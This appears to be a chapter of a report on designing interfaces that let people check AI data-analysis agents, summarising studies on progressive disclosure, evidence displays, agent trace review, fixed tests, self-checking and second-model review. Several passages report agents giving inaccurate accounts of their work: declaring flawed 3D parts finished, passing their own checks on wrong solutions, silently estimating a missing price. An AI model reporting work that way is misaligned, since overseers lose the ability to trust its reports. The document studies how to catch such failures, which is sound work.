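An interface can show a sample of a large table, but a random sample easily misses rare faults. If one row in 1,000 is faulty, a random sample of 100 rows has about a 10% chance of including a faulty row. Showing the first 100 rows may be worse, because many tables are sorted by date and those rows would not include a change of format halfway through the year.

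Faulty joins are especially hard to detect in samples. Suppose a system samples a random tenth of the orders and, separately, a random tenth of the payments. The order with two instalments appears twice only if the sample includes the order and both payments, which has a 1 in 1,000 chance. Sampling the orders first and then fetching all their payments keeps both instalments with the order. Khurana's system tests code on 10, 100 and 1,000 rows before running it on everything. It caught the 260-fold join at 100 rows, but that fault affected nearly the whole table, while the instalments affect only a few orders.

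Summaries calculated over the whole table don't miss rare rows, but they lose the connections between columns. For example, *RADAR* includes records whose end time is before their start time, even though the distributions of start and end times can each look normal. If someone writes a rule for such contradictions, software can count them and show the rows in the interface. It can do the same for rows that a filter removed or a join failed to match, which are usually more informative than random rows.

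When data are private, the person checking an analysis may not be allowed to see the rows. OpenAI's agent lets people query only tables they already have permission to use. If they lack access, it reports this or uses another dataset they are allowed to see. Switching datasets can change the answer, for instance if the substitute excludes logged-out users, so the interface should name the table the agent used.

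An interface can often show a ledger of row counts even when it can't show the rows, though small counts may identify someone. If a clinic's table has only one patient from a certain village, a row with the village's name and a count of 1 reveals something about that patient. Hiding small groups protects the people in them, but the visible counts then no longer add up, and a checker can't tell whether a missing group was hidden or lost unless the interface marks the gap.

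Keeping rows from the model can also lower its accuracy. *Fan Out or Relay?* (2026) varied what a planning model could see when different owners held the tables. Seeing the rows that earlier queries returned made no clear difference on questions about one owner's data, but it raised accuracy by 18.1 percentage points on questions that needed data from two owners. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* recommends that a model normally plan its calculation before it sees any values, so that it can't adjust the plan to make a result look right, but the paper didn't test this.

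To protect private data, four of the 18 visualisation practitioners in *Vibe Analysis* used local or isolated models, and three gave the model substitute data. A person can inspect every row of the substitute data and use it to check the code's logic, but it won't contain the real table's repeated orders or odd placeholders unless someone put them there. The row counts and missing values still have to come from a run on the real data.

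## What to show first and what to fold away

The November table has only five orders, but the code, steps, assumptions, row counts and rows behind the answer would fill a screen. For an analysis with 30 steps, they would fill many screens, and the reader would have to search them for the one line that reveals a mistake.

*Cognitive load* is the mental effort a task demands of working memory, which holds the few things a person is thinking about at the moment. To judge whether "2 of 4 orders" is the right share, the seller has to keep the question, the filter and both numbers in mind, which is harder if the filter is on another screen. Even without overloading memory, a crowded display can keep the seller from noticing the important line.

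*Progressive disclosure* means showing a summary first and giving further detail only on request. Designers have used it since the Xerox Star, an office computer of the early 1980s, originally to hide advanced controls from beginners. The same reasoning applies to data analysis. If details compete for attention, the first view should contain only a few, and people can open the rest. But this only works if people open the details that would reveal a mistake.

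### The mood meter

Springer and Whittaker (2018), in *Progressive Disclosure*, proposed using the technique to explain what an algorithm does. They had built a web page that rated how positive or negative a person's writing was, using a simple statistical model with a weight for each of 600 words. One version showed a gauge for the whole text, and the other also coloured each word by its weight.

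In the first study, 74 people recruited online tried both versions. Beforehand, they expected the one with coloured words to be slightly more accurate. Afterwards, 37 preferred each version. Thirteen complained that the colours were distracting or annoying, but scores on a standard workload questionnaire showed no difference between the versions, so the study is weak evidence that detail increases cognitive load.

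More worryingly, nearly a quarter of the people who preferred the plain gauge did so because they thought it took the whole context of their writing into account, although both versions used the same word weights. The gauge also hid individual mistakes. One participant who saw the word "isolated" marked as unimportant "couldn't get past that", but someone with only the gauge would not have seen the mistake.

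The second study consisted of interviews with 12 students. Half of them saw the coloured words only after finishing their text and pressing a button labelled "How was this rating calculated?" Several students wanted to see only the few words that mattered most, while one pressed the button and then asked for more explanation. Springer and Whittaker therefore suggested, but did not test, a button that first gives a one-sentence explanation, then the most influential words, then the others, and finally details of the model.

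They were mainly concerned with whether people would accept and understand a system. They suggested that people may benefit from early feedback that "hides potential system errors", but someone checking an analysis needs to see those errors. They also observed that people relied on a simple idea of how the system worked and looked more closely only when something contradicted it. A believable number such as "5" doesn't contradict anything, so the seller would have no particular reason to open the details.

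### The flat with three bathrooms

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, found that showing people how a model works can make its mistakes harder to notice. Across four experiments, 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York flats with the help of a simple formula. Some could see the formula and others saw only its result. The formula gave both groups the same predictions.

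One flat had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The formula added $350,000 per bathroom and gave an estimate of $1.5 million, which was far too high. In the first two experiments, people who could see the formula stayed closer to its estimate for this flat than people who couldn't. In the third, people wrote down their own estimates for all the flats before they saw the formula, and the difference disappeared.

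The fourth experiment tested a remedy by showing half of the participants a message in red that pointed out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the message, people who could see the formula again corrected its mistake less than those who could not. With the message, the two groups did not differ significantly, and both gave lower estimates on average.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think that the visible formula overloaded people's attention, so people overlooked the unusual flat. They distinguish this from cognitive load in working memory. But the number of features in the formula had no strong effect on whether people caught the mistake, and the fourth experiment used a formula with only two features, which isn't much to look at. Perhaps people who see a sensible formula are also more inclined to accept its result. The experiments didn't record what people were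 thinking, so they can't show whether either explanation is right.

Both studies predate today's chat assistants and used simple statistical models, so they are more useful for explaining where the advice comes from than as a guide to current tools. In the flat experiment, a message that pointed to the problem helped even with the formula in full view, so the result supports such messages more directly than it supports folding.

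### Collapsible, hover, footer and sidebar displays

In *Seeing to Think*, He and Liu (2026) compared several ways of displaying the same information. They asked 372 people to research a short argumentative essay with a chatbot that cited web pages. Each person wrote about universal health care, rules against misinformation on social media, or editing genes that children inherit. Participants had to exchange at least four rounds of messages with the chatbot, cite at least four sources and write at least 50 words. The median time was about 23 minutes.

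Everyone could see the title, website and a short extract for each source, but in different places. The behavioural data cover 371 people:

| | Collapsible | Hover | Footer | Sidebar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the source details appear | In a list that opens on a click | In a card, when the pointer is on the citation | Below each answer, always open | Beside the citation, always open |
| Participants | 95 | 91 | 92 | 93 |
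| Times the pointer rested on a source card | 5.5 | 6.2 | 26.0 | 33.1 |
| Reading sessions | 4.5 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Total reading time | 69 s | 23 s | 41 s | 52 s |
| Citations in the essay | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.5 | 5.5 |

The figures are averages per person. Surprisingly, people with the collapsible list read the sources most often and for longest in total. He and Liu suggest that deliberately opening something commits people to reading it. It's also possible that people with the collapsible list had to open a source just to find out what it was, in which case some of the extra reading was an unwanted effect of the design. The standard deviation of their reading time was 136 seconds, about twice the average, so a minority probably did most of the reading.

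The displays also affected what people did next. With hover cards, people often inserted a citation and went straight back to writing, whereas they more often went on to look at other sources with the footer or sidebar. People with the sidebar were also more likely to stop writing to look at a source than people with the collapsible list.

Overall, no display differed significantly from the collapsible list in workload, but hover cards became more demanding relative to the list as the chatbot cited more sources. Compared with the list, the sidebar did worse with few sources and better with many, on both how useful people found the sources and how a language model scored their essays for critical thinking. Based on He and Liu's rounded figures, the sidebar overtakes the list at combining sources after about 22 citations, and the average conversation had about 26. However, the number of citations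 depended on how each conversation went and was not randomly assigned, so people who saw many sources may have differed in other ways.

He and Liu found no significant effect of the display on trust, confidence or perceived transparency. They conclude that designers have a "safe zone" in which they can make people do a little more work without losing their trust. The result doesn't establish this, because the study may have missed a real difference. But it does suggest that asking users how transparent a product feels is a poor way to decide what to fold away, since the ratings did not detectably differ even though the displays differed greatly in what they left in view.

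The experiment tested web sources and essay writing, not data analyses. People can read a web source and compare it with the chatbot's sentence, but the evidence for "five items" includes filters and a calculation that they have to follow. He and Liu also didn't plant any errors, so the experiment doesn't show which display would help people notice a wrong claim.

### Unopened details

The main objection to folding details away is that those left closed go unchecked. People have to decide whether to open a detail before they know what it contains, and a believable result gives them little reason to. Most of the ChatGPT users Xie and colleagues interviewed left the folded code closed while the model was working. The participants in Gu and colleagues' study did open folded code and tables, but they had been asked to check the analysis.

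In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) measured how often people open folded evidence. They asked 208 people to judge an AI system's verdicts on eight factual claims. Each verdict came with two evidence documents in boxes that opened on a click. For each claim, participants had five minutes to decide whether to use the verdict or do more research.

Sixty-four per cent of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any. In earlier studies, where the evidence was on external websites, people followed the links only 10–28% of the time. Folding evidence away on the same screen therefore doesn't have to stop people from reading it, at least when their task is to judge the answer and the documents are short.

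Adding a written explanation made people less likely to open all the evidence. Of the participants who saw only the verdict and a certainty score, 83% opened all of it, compared with 55–57% of those who also got an explanation. Data analysis chatbots nearly always provide written explanations, so their users are more like the second group, and most of them have no experimenter asking for a judgment.

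Still, the participants with explanations did not detectably accept more wrong verdicts. Across all groups, people used the AI's verdict in 36% of cases where it was wrong and 73% where it was right. The explanations referred to specific parts of the evidence, so one document may have been enough for some people.

People who trusted the system more also reported using the evidence less, though the correlation was modest (r = −0.29). This suggests a problem with leaving the choice entirely to readers, because those most inclined to accept a wrong answer may be the least likely to open the details. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which appears to report on the same experiment, adds that people relied less on the AI's advice and were more confident in their decisions when they used the evidence. People chose when to use it, so this doesn't show that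 using the evidence caused either difference.

### Evidence before the answer

Another approach is to show people some evidence before the answer. *VArify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this for food scientists. The system answers questions using a large collection of facts that software has extracted from scientific papers, for example that a food contains a certain chemical or that the chemical is linked to a disease.

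Five graduate students first used an ordinary chat window with tables of the retrieved facts beside it. The researchers had deliberately introduced errors, such as swapping positive and negative links to diseases. The students tended to read the answer first and then search the tables for something that matched it. One checked "a couple of strings of information" and decided the answer looked right.

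VArify reverses the order by first showing a short summary of the retrieved facts and a diagram of how they connect. It hides the answer until the user ticks a box to confirm that they have reviewed this material. The diagram uses progressive disclosure, so people start with groups of foods and chemicals, open a group to see individual facts, and open a fact to see the sentence it came from. Lee, Lam and colleagues call the delay *informative friction* because it gives people something useful to look at.

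Six people with experience in food science tried it. One looked for answers in the diagram before ticking the box. Another noticed that the system had interpreted "heart disease" as "pulmonary heart disease", a narrower condition, and corrected it. The same person doubted that blueberries contain curcumin, opened the source and found that researchers had injected the blueberries with it.

But one participant found the delayed answer confusing because the summary didn't seem to relate to the question, and two sometimes overlooked the box. A language model also writes the summary, so it may leave out the fact that would reveal a mistake. And people who have to tick a box every time can easily start doing it out of habit. The study had six participants, no comparison group and no measurement of time or workload, so it can't show whether putting evidence first improves checking, as Lee, Lam and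 colleagues acknowledge.

For the November question, the interface could display "2 of 4 November orders came back; counting units" before it gives the number 5. The seller might then notice the word "units" before having an answer to defend. A forced delay would soon irritate someone who asks 20 quick questions a day. It makes more sense for results that go into a report or lead to an expensive decision. In other cases, the interface can show the same line beside the answer.

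### A screen in three layers

No published study appears to isolate how collapsible detail affects the number of errors people find in a data analysis. Kazemitabaar and colleagues designed both Stepwise and Phasewise around progressive disclosure, but these systems also differed from the chat interface in several other ways, and people still felt overwhelmed by Phasewise. Research on similar tasks doesn't answer this question either. For example, *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025) compares plain text with three interactive formats, but for the steps of maths problems. A direct test would give two groups the same faulty and correct analyses on the same screen, with the details open for one group and closed for the other.

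The following design for the November question is therefore an inference from the evidence on other tasks. The seller sees the first layer without clicking on anything:

```text
Customers returned 5 units of products ordered in November.

"Items" can mean    units: 5  |  different products: 2
Orders counted      2 of the 4 placed in November
Filters             placed in November; status "Returned to Seller"
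! Check failed      The file ends on 27 November. Later orders may be missing.
```

Clicking on the 5 opens the second layer beside the answer:

```text
5 orders in the file
  → 4 placed in November
  → 2 returned:   4 November    A-114   3 units
                  19 November   D-552   2 units
  → 3 + 2 = 5 units

Left out: 1 October order, 2 November orders not returned
Also assumed: "November" means every November in the file (there is one)
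Checks passed: no repeated orders; no missing quantities
```

The third layer contains the code, the full tables, any failed attempts and the software versions. The reasons for this arrangement are as follows:

| Item | Layer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Both readings of "items" | 1 | The choice changes the answer, and only the seller knows which reading is right |
| Filters | 1 | A missing filter leaves no trace in a believable number |
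| "2 of the 4" | 1 | Any share the seller works out depends on the right total |
| Failed check | 1 | The seller has no other reason to suspect that orders are missing |
| Steps, row counts and returned orders | 2 | They explain a number that the seller already wants to check, and can be long |
| Assumptions that don't affect the result | 2 | They may matter for next year's file, but not for this answer |
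| Passed checks | 2 | They call for no action, and a long list could distract or reassure too much |
| Code and full tables | 3 | They are exact, but take time and often skill to read |
| Failed attempts and software versions | 3 | They help someone repeat or investigate the analysis |

A seller who reads Python may want to skip the summary and go straight to the code, so the third layer should also be available directly from the first.

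In a report with many numbers, a panel that stays open beside the text may work better than separate pop-ups, if He and Liu's result for many sources carries over. The interface can also connect claims that share evidence. Bond and colleagues' documents mark phrases that refer to the same data, so readers can compare them. If the seller opened "5 units", the screen could highlight a later sentence about "the most returned product", which depends on the same two orders.

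### What should stay in view

The first layer should generally show anything that someone given a wrong answer would otherwise have no reason to look for. Four kinds of information meet this test. Nobody has directly shown that keeping them visible helps people catch more errors in data analyses, but there are good reasons to expect it.

*Filters* belong in the first layer because a missing one is easy to overlook. If the model had left out the month filter, the first layer would list only the status, and the seller could compare that line with the question. When the filters don't fit on one line, the interface could prioritize those the question mentions and those the model added on its own.

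*Denominators* also need to appear next to their percentages. In the South African example, the share of all mobile visitors and the share of those with a filled cart both look plausible, so neither would prompt a user to open a panel. Adding "of all mobile visitors" takes little space and makes clear which share is reported.

*Assumptions that change the answer* should be visible, along with their consequences. A system can often find them by rerunning the analysis under each alternative it knows of. Here, counting products instead of units changes the answer from 5 to 2, so the first layer shows both readings. Restricting the analysis to a single year doesn't change the answer, so that assumption can go on the second layer to keep the first list short. A line that always states what the model counted ("units", "orders", "customers") would partly protect the seller if the model overlooks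 an alternative.

*Failed checks* have the most support from experiments. The red message about the flat worked with or without a visible formula. In an exploratory part of *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), people followed a wrong AI suggestion less often when its explanation made the mistake more obvious, for example by highlighting the point where the AI's route through a maze crossed a wall. Only 16 and 15 participants saw the two new versions of the explanation, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

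A display can make failures stand out without showing everything else. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) describes an overview of a model's reasoning in which each step is a small circle on a line. Steps with errors are red, and red arcs connect them to the later steps they affect. Users can filter the display to the most important steps. A similar display for a data analysis would mark a faulty join and the total that depends on it.

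The message has to state what is wrong, for example "The file ends on 27 November", so that the seller can decide at once whether to get a newer file. A small "1 issue" label would require another click to see the problem.

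## Reviewing long runs with the help of automated checks

The analysis of the November returns has three lines of code, so a seller could check all of them. If the seller asked an agent why returns had risen over the year, the agent might clean several files, try a dozen explanations and train a model to predict returns. All of this can take hundreds of steps. At 30 seconds a step, a person would have to read for an hour and 40 minutes to get through a trace of 200 steps, and few people would do that.

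A summary is quicker to read, but it can hide the step that failed. "Cleaned the order data" could describe a step that corrected a few dates, or one that also deleted every order without a delivery date. Small error rates also add up over long runs. If each step had a 1% chance of introducing a mistake, independently of the others, only about 37% of 100-step runs would contain none. This is only a rough guide, because agents fix some of their mistakes and not every mistake affects the answer. Someone checking a long run can look closely at only a few steps, and needs help choosing them.

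### Three studies of a web agent

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied how people check the work of Magentic-UI, a Microsoft Research agent that operates a web browser. Its trace shows the plan, every action with an explanation, and screenshots. They ran three studies with 12 participants each, all employees of a large technology company who had some experience with agents.

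In the first study, participants ran three tasks at the same time, as people might at work while an agent is busy. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them found the correct answer. Only two participants noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price. Another saw that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website but decided, "I'm just gonna trust it." Participants found the trace long and repetitive.

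For the second study, the researchers wrote three kinds of shorter summary by hand:

- The *flowchart* showed the agent's main actions as boxes connected by arrows.
- The *citation* summary justified the answer in a short text, with links from phrases to screenshots.
- The *specification* listed the requirements that a correct answer had to meet, with a tick beside those the agent had met, and the assumptions it had made.

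Participants judged three finished tasks with each kind of summary. Two of the three answers were wrong. The full trace was always available.

| | Flowchart | Citation | Specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts on wrong answers | 39% | 52% | 65% |
| Right verdicts on correct answers | 92% | 83% | 100% |
| Average time per task | 6.5 min | 6.5 min | 8.7 min |

People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart can encourage this mistake, because it may show the agent visiting sensible websites in a sensible order without showing that it misread one of the pages. The specification may have done best partly because its tasks were easier, since each kind of summary was tested on different tasks. The gap between 39% and 65% is also only six verdicts (9 of 23 versus 15 of 23).

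#### The final design

The third study tested an interface that combined the specification with the full trace. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Clicking a requirement or assumption took the user to the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary trace. Half of the answers were wrong, and participants had about five minutes per answer.

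| | Ordinary trace | New interface | Hedges' *g* (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts | 73% | 77% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time taken to reject a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer, from 1 to 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

Hedges' *g* is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the individual values are. It includes a small correction for small samples. People rejected wrong answers 41 seconds faster on average with the new interface. The times had a standard deviation of about 62 seconds, and 41/62 is 0.66, or 0.65 with the correction and less rounding. The minus sign means that the new interface took less time. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

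The intervals are wide because the samples are small. The interval for time includes zero, so the new interface may not save any time. The interval for confidence only just excludes zero.

The averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report imply that participants rejected 13 of the 24 wrong answers and missed 11 with each interface. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from two correct answers that participants wrongly rejected with the ordinary trace. With the new interface, participants felt surer about the wrong answers they missed.

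The green ticks are a plausible cause. The researchers had put a tick beside every requirement that was recorded as met in the agent's trace, even if the record was false. One participant said that a tick made the system seem "100% confident". Participants also tended to check what was easy to check, such as arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere.

These results may not carry over to other users or to data analysis. All the participants worked for one large company, and they could redo the web tasks in a browser, which may have helped them equally with both interfaces. The researchers also wrote the requirements, assumptions and highlights by hand, and software that generated them would add its own mistakes.

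### Following and questioning a data analysis

Several systems apply similar ideas to data analysis. AdaLens, the timeline by Liu and colleagues, is meant for runs in which an agent follows several lines of inquiry at once. One model, the orchestrator, divides the question into plans and gives them to worker agents, which write code and report findings. Lines on the timeline connect each finding to the data columns it uses, and columns used in more findings have larger labels. In an analysis of November returns, a finding with no line to `order_date` would suggest that the agent forgot to filter by month. If the agent had filtered for the wrong month, though, the line would look normal.

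Users can pause or end one plan while the others continue. They can also click on a finding and tell the orchestrator to focus on it, ignore it or explain it further. In one case study, a social media analyst wanted to understand "hot_degree", an unexplained column in a Twitter dataset. The analyst ended one of the two initial plans. The other plan's result showed that three columns were closely related to hot_degree, so the analyst added a plan to model it from those three. The resulting formula accounted for about 95% of the variation in hot_degree, but this good fit doesn't prove that the column was originally calculated this way.

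Besides two such case studies, Liu and colleagues gave 12 students 15 minutes of set tasks, which nine finished without extra help. When the students then explored freely, 11 went back to earlier findings and looked at the columns or evidence behind them. So people do use the timeline to look things up, but the study didn't compare it with another interface or include known mistakes to find. In a session of only about an hour, the social media analyst also said it was easy "to get lost in the middle" when related results were far apart.

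AdaLens leaves it to the user to decide which finding looks doubtful. Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *MUSE*, add a second agent that watches the first and points out suspicious steps. It works as follows:

1. When the first agent finishes a stage, such as cleaning the data, MUSE describes that stage at five levels of detail, from a title to the raw code and output. The user chooses the level with a slider.
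2. MUSE compares the stage with a list of suspicious patterns and attaches a warning if one fits.
3. The user can drag a stage into the chat and ask about it. MUSE looks up the relevant files before it answers.
4. The user can highlight a result and select "Help me verify". MUSE suggests several verification plans. Once the user picks one, it can write a script and run it in the sandbox without changing the analysis.

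In the paper's example, a sales manager wants to forecast demand. MUSE flags the agent's use of `dropna()`, which deletes every row with a missing value and so removed the early part of each product's sales history. The manager then asks MUSE to verify the forecasting model's accuracy score. A script recomputes the score and gets the same number, which rules out an arithmetic error. But the script would also reproduce an inflated score if the agent had mistakenly trained the model on the test data.

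A test of MUSE compared it with two other interfaces, with five people using each of the three. One of the others showed raw logs, and the other showed layered summaries with the same kind of warnings as MUSE but no tools for acting on them. Each person directed an agent in building two prediction models, such as one predicting which customers would cancel a contract, and had 30 minutes per task.

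| | Raw logs | Layered summaries | MUSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful tasks | 5 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Average time | 26 min | 19 min | 17 min |
| Average confidence in the result | 4.2 | 2.6 | 5.8 |

People using MUSE were significantly faster than people using the raw logs, but not significantly faster than people using the layered summaries. People with the summaries succeeded as often as people with MUSE, yet they were the least confident group, even though people with the raw logs failed half of their tasks. With five people in each group this could be chance, but it is another reason not to judge an interface by how confident its users feel.

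People resolved an average of 2.8 warnings with MUSE and 0.8 with the layered summaries. They mostly acted on warnings with an obvious remedy. They requested changes seven times in response to warnings about how the agent had tested its model, but only twice in response to warnings about the meaning of the data, although unverified assumptions about columns accounted for 56% of all warnings. People may not have known enough about the data to decide. They used "Help me verify" only five times in total, so the study provides little evidence about whether the verification plans catch mistakes.

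BobFlow changes how the analysis is done so that reviewers have less to reconstruct afterwards. *Demonstration of BobFlow* (Bai, Huang and Li, 2026) describes an agent that builds a graph of operators, each of which does one job, such as loading a file, joining two tables or filtering rows. The system stores the result of every operator and saves a version after each of the agent's actions. A user can open the data at any point in the graph, or return to an earlier version and continue from there. The system then recalculates only the operators that changed.

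In their example, an analyst compares the average ratings of film genres. About 20% of the ratings are missing after a join, and the analyst traces the graph forward to an operator that drops them. The analyst asks the agent to count the missing ratings as zero instead, and the genres' ratings fall by 0.6. The graph makes it easy to find the step that dropped the rows, but the correction is doubtful, since a missing rating doesn't mean somebody gave the film zero. Seeing the result of each option before choosing one would have helped the analyst.

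Bai and colleagues found that BobFlow made the agent more accurate. On the KramaBench questions about messy files, GPT-5.2 scored 79.1% with BobFlow and 68.3% with an agent that wrote ordinary scripts, and each task cost slightly less with BobFlow. They did not test BobFlow with users.

### Fixed tests

Software can run some checks after every step without a person or a language model. For the November analysis, a system could add:

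```python
assert (orders.quantity > 0).all()
assert (nov.order_date.dt.month == 11).all()
assert len(back) <= len(nov) <= len(orders)
assert back.quantity.sum() <= nov.quantity.sum()
```

In Python, `assert` stops the program if a condition is false. The first line checks a range, the second checks the filter, the third compares row counts and the fourth compares totals. If the model had not filtered by month, the second line would stop the program at October's order. The interface could then follow the recorded links from that step to the answer and mark the affected sentences in red.

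Yan and colleagues built checks like these into an agent. Before a filter runs, their system checks whether the value occurs in the column. If the value is missing, the system rejects the filter only if it has the complete list of values. In the November table, it would reject "Returned" and give the agent the two values that occur, "Returned to Seller" and "Delivered to Buyer". The system also requires an explicit rule for matching the rows of two tables. If a filter or join returns nothing, the system looks for the cause but lets the agent decide what to do, since an empty result can be correct.

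Across 1,054 tasks, normal-looking wrong answers fell from 405 with the agent DS-STAR to 289 with the new system. Mistakes in transforming data, such as faulty joins, fell from 12.4% to 3.7% of delivered answers, while choosing the wrong data fell only from 17.6% to 15.6%. The new system also searches files differently, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the checks. But the difference between the two kinds of mistake makes sense, because software can check whether a value occurs in a column but not whether the user meant a different column.

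Strict checks can also suppress correct answers. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) tested agents that fetch lists of records from a service that sometimes returns faulty data without an error message. On types of fault that the designers hadn't seen when they wrote the checks, wrong lists fell from 37.8% to 11.5%, but correct lists also fell, from 56.7% to 7.1%, so the agents gave no list in most cases. When the data were sound, the checks did no harm. Withholding an answer makes sense before an expensive decision, but for everyday questions a visible warning would usually be more useful.

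Designers also tend to write tests for mistakes they have already seen. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) reviews 15 incidents in a personal assistant system that had 827 fixed checks of its configuration and behaviour. The checks prevented none of the incidents, partly because a failure they had prevented would not have been counted as an incident. After each incident led to new checks, the system blocked 87% of repeats. This evidence comes from one system, but it suggests adding a test whenever somebody finds a mistake, such as a test for duplicate orders after the first faulty join.

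### Agents that check their own work

An agent can write its own checks for a task. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured how well this works for ten agents on 89 command-line tasks, such as repairing a program. For each run, they recreated the state in which the agent first had a complete solution, ran the task's official test on it, and compared the result with the agent's own verdict.

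The agents checked their solutions in 99.5% of runs. On average, they detected 61% of the wrong solutions and repaired 49% of the errors they detected. When an agent's check reported an error, the solution was wrong 93% of the time, but when the check reported no error, the solution was right only 52% of the time.

Even for Claude Opus 4.8, one of the strongest models in the test, a passed check was weak evidence that a solution was right. Of every 100 first solutions, about 49 were right and 51 were wrong. The model's checks passed 44 of the right ones and 21 of the wrong ones, so about a third of the 65 solutions that passed were wrong. Weaker models produced more wrong solutions, which made their passed checks even weaker evidence.

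Stronger models did not detect a larger share of their errors. GPT-5.5 detected 50% of its errors and repaired 75% of those it detected, while the small model Qwen3.5-9B detected 70% and repaired 24% of those. Perhaps the few mistakes that a strong model makes are harder to notice. Newer models have since replaced most of these models. The rates could well be worse for data analysis, because a wrong average doesn't produce an error message, as a broken program often does.

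Self-checking is still worthwhile. The agents' average accuracy rose from 32% to 57% between the first complete solution and the end of the run. But users would learn much less from a label such as "checked by the agent" than they might think.

Requiring an agent to measure its work before declaring it finished can also make its reports of success more reliable. *Done Is Not Correct* (2026) tested agents that design three-dimensional parts. When they worked in a single attempt, they declared 153 of 156 parts finished, and 22 of these looked valid but failed at least one requirement. When the agents had to measure each part first, the number of such failures fell to five of 156. The share of "finished" parts that were correct rose from 64% to 96%, though the agents declared fewer parts finished.

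In data analysis, the equivalent is to recompute each figure from the original table with separate code before writing the sentence that reports it. This should catch many slips in totals and averages. But an agent asked for a part with a 10 mm hole has a number to measure against, while the seller didn't specify what counts as an item.

### Second opinions

Running the same model again is a weak check, because it tends to repeat its mistakes. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) had 15 small models make rough estimates of quantities. On a scale where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means perfectly matching ones, the errors of two answers by the same model had a correlation of 0.91. For two different models, it was 0.59. If *r* is this correlation, the number of independent answers that *n* answers are worth is:

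*n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)*

Thirty answers from the same model therefore count as 30 / (1 + 29 × 0.906), or about 1.1, independent answers. With different models, the number of independent answers could not exceed 1/0.59, or about 1.7, no matter how many answers were collected.

Models that can inspect the data probably share fewer errors than small models that guess. In the satellite imagery test *EarthRecord*, for instance, models often got a question wrong in one run and right in another. Disagreement between two runs is a good reason to look closer, though runs that agree may have made the same mistake.

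A different model is a better choice of reviewer, but it is not fully independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models share more errors if they come from the same developer, and also if they are individually accurate. The best available reviewer may therefore miss some of the errors that the best available analyst makes.

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested whether review improves when a second model takes part. The test used *seeded errors*, known mistakes placed in material to see whether a reviewer finds them. Claude Opus 4.6 had written 30 items (code, tutorials and presentation scripts), each with five seeded errors. Two fresh reviews by the same model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7%. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so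 GPT-5.4 may have been the better reviewer. A small model from another company did no better than the original model.

Song worked alone and could not verify some of the older review records, and the material contained no finished data analyses. Still, even the mixed pair missed 43% of the errors.

### Why the November error passes

If the model answers 5 when the seller wants to count products, the four fixed tests all pass, because the dates, row counts and totals are in order. The system then has the model recompute the figure in SQL:

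```sql
SELECT SUM(quantity) FROM orders
WHERE EXTRACT(MONTH FROM order_date) = 11
  AND order_status = 'Returned to Seller';
```

This also gives 5. Finally, a second model reads the question, the code and the answer. Adding up quantities is a sensible way to count items, so the model approves, and the wrong answer has passed every check.

All of these checks start after the mistake. They test whether the program correctly counts units, and it does. The same checks would do better with the other mistakes that the model could make with this table:

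| Mistake | Fixed tests | Recomputation in separate code | Review by a second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks for "Returned" and reports 0 | Caught if a test looks up the column's values | Caught if the new code uses the right value | Caught if the reviewer sees the column's values |
| Forgets the month | Caught by the date test | Caught if the new code starts from the question | Likely to be caught |
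| Divides by all five orders | Caught only if a test specifies the denominator | Caught if the new code starts from the question | Likely to be caught |
| Writes "two customers" for two products | Missed | Missed, as the number matches | Caught if the reviewer compares sentence and code |
| Counts units instead of products | Missed | Missed if the new code also counts units | Missed if the reviewer also thinks of units |

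A second model has a better chance of exposing the misreading if it sees the question and the data but not the first model's code or answer. If it counts products, the two answers differ, and the interface can show the seller both. But the second model may misread the question the same way. Suppose each model independently takes "items" to mean units four times out of five. Both would count units in 64% of cases, and they would disagree in only 32%. If the models tend to interpret questions the same way, they would disagree even less often. Computing an answer for every reading, as Xu, Lin and Ma did, should be more reliable.

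The seller can also supply the missing information through a tiny test file, like the ones a researcher in O'Brien and colleagues' survey made. The file could contain one returned order for three units of A-114, and the system could ask the seller how many items came back. If the seller says one and the program prints 3, the program isn't counting what the seller meant. With the seller's answer, the system can run the same test on every later version of the analysis.

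The interface shouldn't put a green tick beside the answer if nobody has tested the interpretation. A line such as "Recomputed: 5 units. Not checked: whether 'items' means units" takes little more space and shows the seller the one thing the software couldn't check.

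## Analytic choices that the displayed record leaves out

Fixed tests, recomputation and second opinions examine only the displayed analysis. That analysis can mislead people if the analyst tried several others and kept the one with the best result, even if it contains no errors or made-up data and all its code and data are visible.

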